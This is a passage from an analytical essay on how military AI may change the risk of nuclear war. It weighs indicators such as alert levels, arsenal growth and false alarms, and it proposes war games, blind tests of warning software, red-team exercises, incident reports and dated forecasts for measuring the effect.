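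The effect of domination without an attack is harder to judge. If a leading state forced the others to disarm this way, the risk of a nuclear exchange would fall. But the dominant state would probably keep some weapons, and it could use them without fearing retaliation. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, did so when no other country had them. Under such domination, the risk would depend on the restraint of one government and its successors, or on the AI itself if that government lost control of it.

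The conquered countries would also have lost their independence, which an estimate of nuclear risk doesn't include. Their citizens might reasonably prefer a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war to permanent foreign rule. Verified disarmament lets countries stay independent, because each one agrees to it and can withdraw, but the option to withdraw also makes it less permanent than conquest.

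## Signs that would show which way the effect runs

Nobody can test claims about superintelligence until someone builds it. But militaries already use simpler AI, and if it is changing the risk of nuclear war, there should be signs.

The absence of a nuclear war is very weak evidence of which way the effect runs. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and still about 82 percent if it is 2 percent. Ten years without a war therefore favor the lower figure by only about 1.1 to 1, and reaching ten-to-one odds would take more than 220 such years. In the better of the two earlier worked cases, AI cut the yearly risk from 1.0 to 0.9 percent, and confirming that change at the same ten-to-one odds would take more than 2,000 years without a war. Even a war would favor 2 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one, and investigators would still have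 to work out whether AI had contributed to it.

Analysts therefore have to look at things that change often enough to observe, such as alert levels, purchases and false alarms. A change in one of these is informative only if its likelihood depends on whether AI is raising or lowering the risk.

### Where the indicators stand in late 2026

About 4,012 warheads were deployed on missiles or at bases with aircraft in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China and India may now occasionally put a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. Gorgoń's *Launch on warning* (2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of how its doctrine is changing than its growing number of warheads. This makes sense, because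 a state can't launch on warning without good sensors and fast communications, however many warheads it has.

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, to about 620 warheads according to SIPRI or about 600 according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), but AI may have little to do with that growth. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that the size of the force has followed leaders' judgments about who China's main adversary is. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks widening gaps in perception increasingly shape US–China nuclear relations, more than deliberate strategy does. AI could widen those gaps, but they would exist without it.

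China's choice of weapons is also hard to interpret. By January it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three fields of silos, and on July 6 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. A state might build silos and plan to launch on warning because it feared that AI could find its truck-mounted missiles, or because it wanted many more missiles quickly.

The US command in charge of nuclear forces is enthusiastic about AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes its commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analyzing large streams of data. The remark shows that the command has adopted AI, but not whether it uses the tools to check evidence or to replace it.

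The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms from the Chinese side. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification, and suggests judging it as a voluntary confidence-building measure. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

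| Indicator | If AI is stabilizing | If AI is destabilizing | Who can observe it | Faking and other causes | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert levels and launch-on-warning policy | Fewer missiles on high alert; more states plan to wait for confirmation | More states prepare to launch on warning | Intelligence agencies; outside analysts in part | Declarations are cheap; rivalry and new silos have the same effect | 2,100–2,200 warheads on high alert (SIPRI); China apparently moving toward launch on warning |
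| Delegation of launch authority | Leaders keep it or take it back | Officers or machines can launch if leaders go silent | Almost nobody outside the command | A state may bluff to deter an attack | North Korea declared automatic retaliation in 2022; little else is public |
| Submarine patrols and missile dispersal | Launchers stay in garrison in a crisis; patrols stay routine | Sudden dispersal, especially after a rival improves its tracking | Satellites for launchers and ports; navies for submarines | Decoys, exercises and new equipment | China filling silos and testing submarine missiles; most patrol data secret |
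| Arsenal growth | Stable or shrinking arsenals | Growth in states that fear tracking or missile defense | Outside analysts, roughly | Hidden warheads; political rivalry | 12,187 warheads in total; China growing fastest (SIPRI) |
| AI purchases for warning and command | Tools that check data and equipment | Tools that give a single verdict or remove a human step | The public in part for the US; few people elsewhere | Secret contracts; "AI" as a sales label | US plans include both kinds |
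| Disclosed false alarms | Fewer serious alarms, and faster dismissal | More serious alarms, or slower dismissal | The state concerned, unless it publishes | A secretive state looks safe and an honest one looks unsafe | No current counts |
| Time for decisions in exercises | Leaders get longer to check a warning | Leaders get less time, or only a ready-made option | Participants; sometimes foreign intelligence | Staged exercises; faster missiles also cut the time | Apparently not public |
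| Incident agreements | Rivals use them to explain accidents | Rivals ignore them or lie through them | The governments involved | An announcement may have no staff behind it | US–China channel agreed; staffing unclear (EconoTimes) |

China's alert posture and arsenal are the most worrying signs. But the same rivalry with the United States could explain both, so counting them as two independent signs of AI's effect would be overconfident.

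Small changes in warhead totals mean little. SIPRI's number of deployed warheads is about 200 higher than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's, so a rise of 100 in one year could easily be an error. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* reports that the worldwide total is still declining, but this is mostly because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, so the decline is not evidence of AI's effect.

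New promises about human control would be a weak sign, because they are easy to make. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily disavowed letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. A specific rule would be a stronger sign, such as a requirement that two separately analyzed sensors confirm an attack before anyone briefs the president on options for retaliation. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

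Comparing countries would help separate the effect of AI from other causes. If AI tracking is frightening states, the reaction should be strongest in those with small, mobile arsenals and technologically advanced rivals, and it should follow advances in tracking. Britain, which relies on submarines that are hard to find, should react much less than Pakistan or North Korea. Horowitz's theory about second-strike confidence predicts a similar pattern. If every state raised its alert level after the same political crisis, AI would be a less likely explanation. But with only nine nuclear states, a few unusual cases could hide the pattern or create a false one.

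### Working through one update

Bayes' rule shows how much a single sign should change an analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that AI tracking is making states fear losing their second-strike capability, and then reliable evidence emerges that a state has adopted launch on warning.

The numbers here are invented. Political rivalry alone had a 50 percent chance of causing the change. If the hypothesis about AI is true, fear of tracking had a separate 20 percent chance of causing it. The change then had a 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 percent chance of happening if the hypothesis is true, and a 50 percent chance if it is false. The new probability of the hypothesis is

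(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 55 percent.

A state's adoption of launch on warning is a dramatic change in nuclear policy, but it raises the analyst's probability that advanced AI increases the risk of nuclear war only from 50 to 55 percent. If the state had not adopted it, the probability would have fallen to about 44 percent.

The same change would be stronger evidence in a state that had little other reason to make it. If rivalry had a 5 percent chance of causing the change, the two likelihoods would be 24 and 5 percent, and the probability would rise to about 83 percent. China has many other reasons to change its posture, so its move toward launch on warning is weaker evidence. Internal documents showing that Chinese planners were worried about AI tracking would be more informative than the move itself.

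Even strong evidence for this hypothesis would not show that AI raises the total risk, because AI could also be reducing other risks. In the better of the worked cases, the yearly risk from false alarms would have to triple, from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, to cancel AI's overall benefit.

### Crisis games with and without AI

Researchers could use randomized games to measure how AI advice changes people's decisions, which they could not do with experiments on language models alone. Teams of officers and former officials would play the leaders of two fictional nuclear states, and researchers would randomly give AI advisers to neither side, one side or both. The games in which both sides have AI matter most for the net effect, because they would show whether each side hurries when it expects the other to be faster. Some scenarios should contain a real attack, as in the experiment proposed earlier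 with the 1980 displays.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough players. Suppose 10 percent of teams without AI use nuclear weapons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent among teams with AI, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 teams of each kind. To detect a rise to 30 percent, they would need about 60 of each. Few people have ever advised a leader on nuclear weapons, so most players would lack that experience. Researchers could get more data from each team by having it play several scenarios and by measuring behavior that is more common than nuclear use, such as whether the team asks for confirmation from a second sensor and how long it waits before taking an irreversible step.

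Such war games would reveal almost no secrets if they used fictional countries and commercial AI models. Real war plans and military software would make them more realistic, but governments would then probably classify the results.

Pessimists should worry less if teams with AI acted on false alarms half as often as teams without it and still recognized real attacks, especially if this held when both sides had AI and little time. If the teams with AI stopped checking the underlying evidence, optimists should worry more. A small study that found no difference should change few minds, because it could easily miss a dangerous effect.

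### Blind tests on archived warning data

A blind test would show whether warning software works on data its developers have never seen. An independent group would withhold part of the archive of satellite and radar data before anyone trained on it, then use it to compare developers' finished software with the current system and with simple conventional checks.

The archive is large enough to test whether software misses fewer than 1 percent of real launches, but testing for much lower rates is harder. If software misses none of *n* real launches, its true miss rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 percent therefore takes 300 launches without a miss. The Space Force figures given earlier imply about five real launches a month, so this would require five years of data. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would require 50 years of data, which covers nearly the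 whole history of American warning satellites and includes sensors that are no longer in use.

The first thing to check is how the software handles the most convincing false alarms. If it rejected alarms that had fooled experienced officers and still flagged every real launch, that would be good evidence of a benefit. If it removed only obvious glare, the test would show little more than that the software saves labor. Neither result would show how the software handles a real nuclear attack, because the archive doesn't contain one.

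This test would expose more secret information than a game with fictional states, because the data show how faint a launch the sensors can detect and where their coverage has gaps. A government could let outside experts with security clearances run the test in a secure facility and publish only a summary, but a rival would have little reason to believe a favorable summary.

### Red-team tests

In a red-team test, a group plays the adversary and tries to make a system fail. The group might feed a warning model misleading data, or give officers a confident but wrong AI summary during an exercise and see whether anyone catches the error. The tests should run on equipment isolated from the live network, because test data reaching a live display caused the 1979 alarm.

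These tests are good at showing that a danger exists. If a small team with ordinary tools repeatedly made both the software and its operators accept a false attack as real, it would be unreasonable to keep treating that system as a safety improvement. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety, because a foreign intelligence agency may have more time and better ideas. The evidence is stronger if several independent teams fail and the crews can also work safely with the AI switched off.

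Red-team results are probably the hardest to share, because a full report would be a guide for attackers. A government could still disclose that a test took place, which broad type of failure it looked for and whether it fixed what it found. Rivals couldn't verify this, but they might copy the test.

### Shared incident reports

Counting false alarms is much more informative than counting years without nuclear war. Suppose serious false alarms happen once every two years without AI and once every four years with it. Two alarms in ten years would favor the lower rate by about three to one.

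The reports would need to use a common definition of a serious alarm and include how long each one took to dismiss and whether AI helped or hindered. Otherwise a state that began reporting honestly would seem to have become more dangerous. A lasting fall in serious alarms, with no rise in the time needed to dismiss them, would suggest that AI lowers the risk. If officers repeatedly trusted a wrong AI output over contrary sensor data, that would suggest AI raises the risk, even if the total number of alarms had fallen.

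Horowitz warns that the information-sharing agreement he proposes could reveal capabilities or help a rival make its AI more reliable. More reliable missile warning may be welcome, since the United States is safer if Russian and Chinese software doesn't raise false alarms, but more reliable software for finding submarines clearly isn't. A warning agreement could therefore be easier to reach if it left out surveillance.

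The new US–China channel could be a place to start, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a channel for serious incidents involving either side's AI models, not for nuclear warning. Perry World House points out that because much AI comes from private companies, standards for testing it are already partly public. Two governments could cite those standards without describing their secret systems. They might begin by exchanging yearly totals and add details of old incidents later.

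### Forecasts with dated questions

Forecasts are the cheapest of these studies and, if they use public information, reveal no secrets. Their main value is that people who disagree about AI have to commit themselves before they know the result. Useful questions have a date and a clear way to settle the answer, for example:

- Will SIPRI estimate that more than 2,500 warheads were on high alert in January 2029?
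- Will the US Defense Department say in a public report before 2029 that China keeps missiles ready to launch on warning in peacetime?
- Will the United States and China both confirm by the end of 2027 that they have used their AI channel for a real incident?
- Will any nuclear-armed state publish a count of its false missile warnings for 2027 or later by the end of 2029?

Suppose a pessimist, because of AI, puts the chance of a yes on the first question at 60 percent, and an optimist puts it at 20 percent. A yes would favor the pessimist's view by three to one, and a no would favor the optimist's by two to one. Any one question could turn out either way for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would take a varied set of questions to show whose view of AI is better. Forecasters should also write down their reasons, because a pessimist could predict alert levels correctly but be wrong about the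 cause.

### What secrecy may keep hidden

Some countries are becoming more secretive. SIPRI reports that Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and that President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France would stop doing so too. Both countries have long been relatively open, so Russia and North Korea are unlikely to start reporting their false alarms soon.

Inspections would not solve the problem completely. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Horowitz notes, they can't directly observe a system's level of autonomy. The same computer could require a human decision on the day of the visit but not a week later. Inspectors would find it even harder to establish whether a government has secretly let officers launch if its leaders die, since the evidence might be a sealed order.

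A government can learn only part of AI's net effect from its own records, because that effect also depends on how frightened its rivals are. Its leaders may also lack accurate information about their own systems. When SIPRI published its estimates, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists warned that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis. If officers hide an AI system's failures from their superiors, governments will not learn of them by exchanging reports.

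Even without secrecy, nobody could know in advance how a particular president would respond to a convincing false warning with ten minutes to decide, and the president may not know either.
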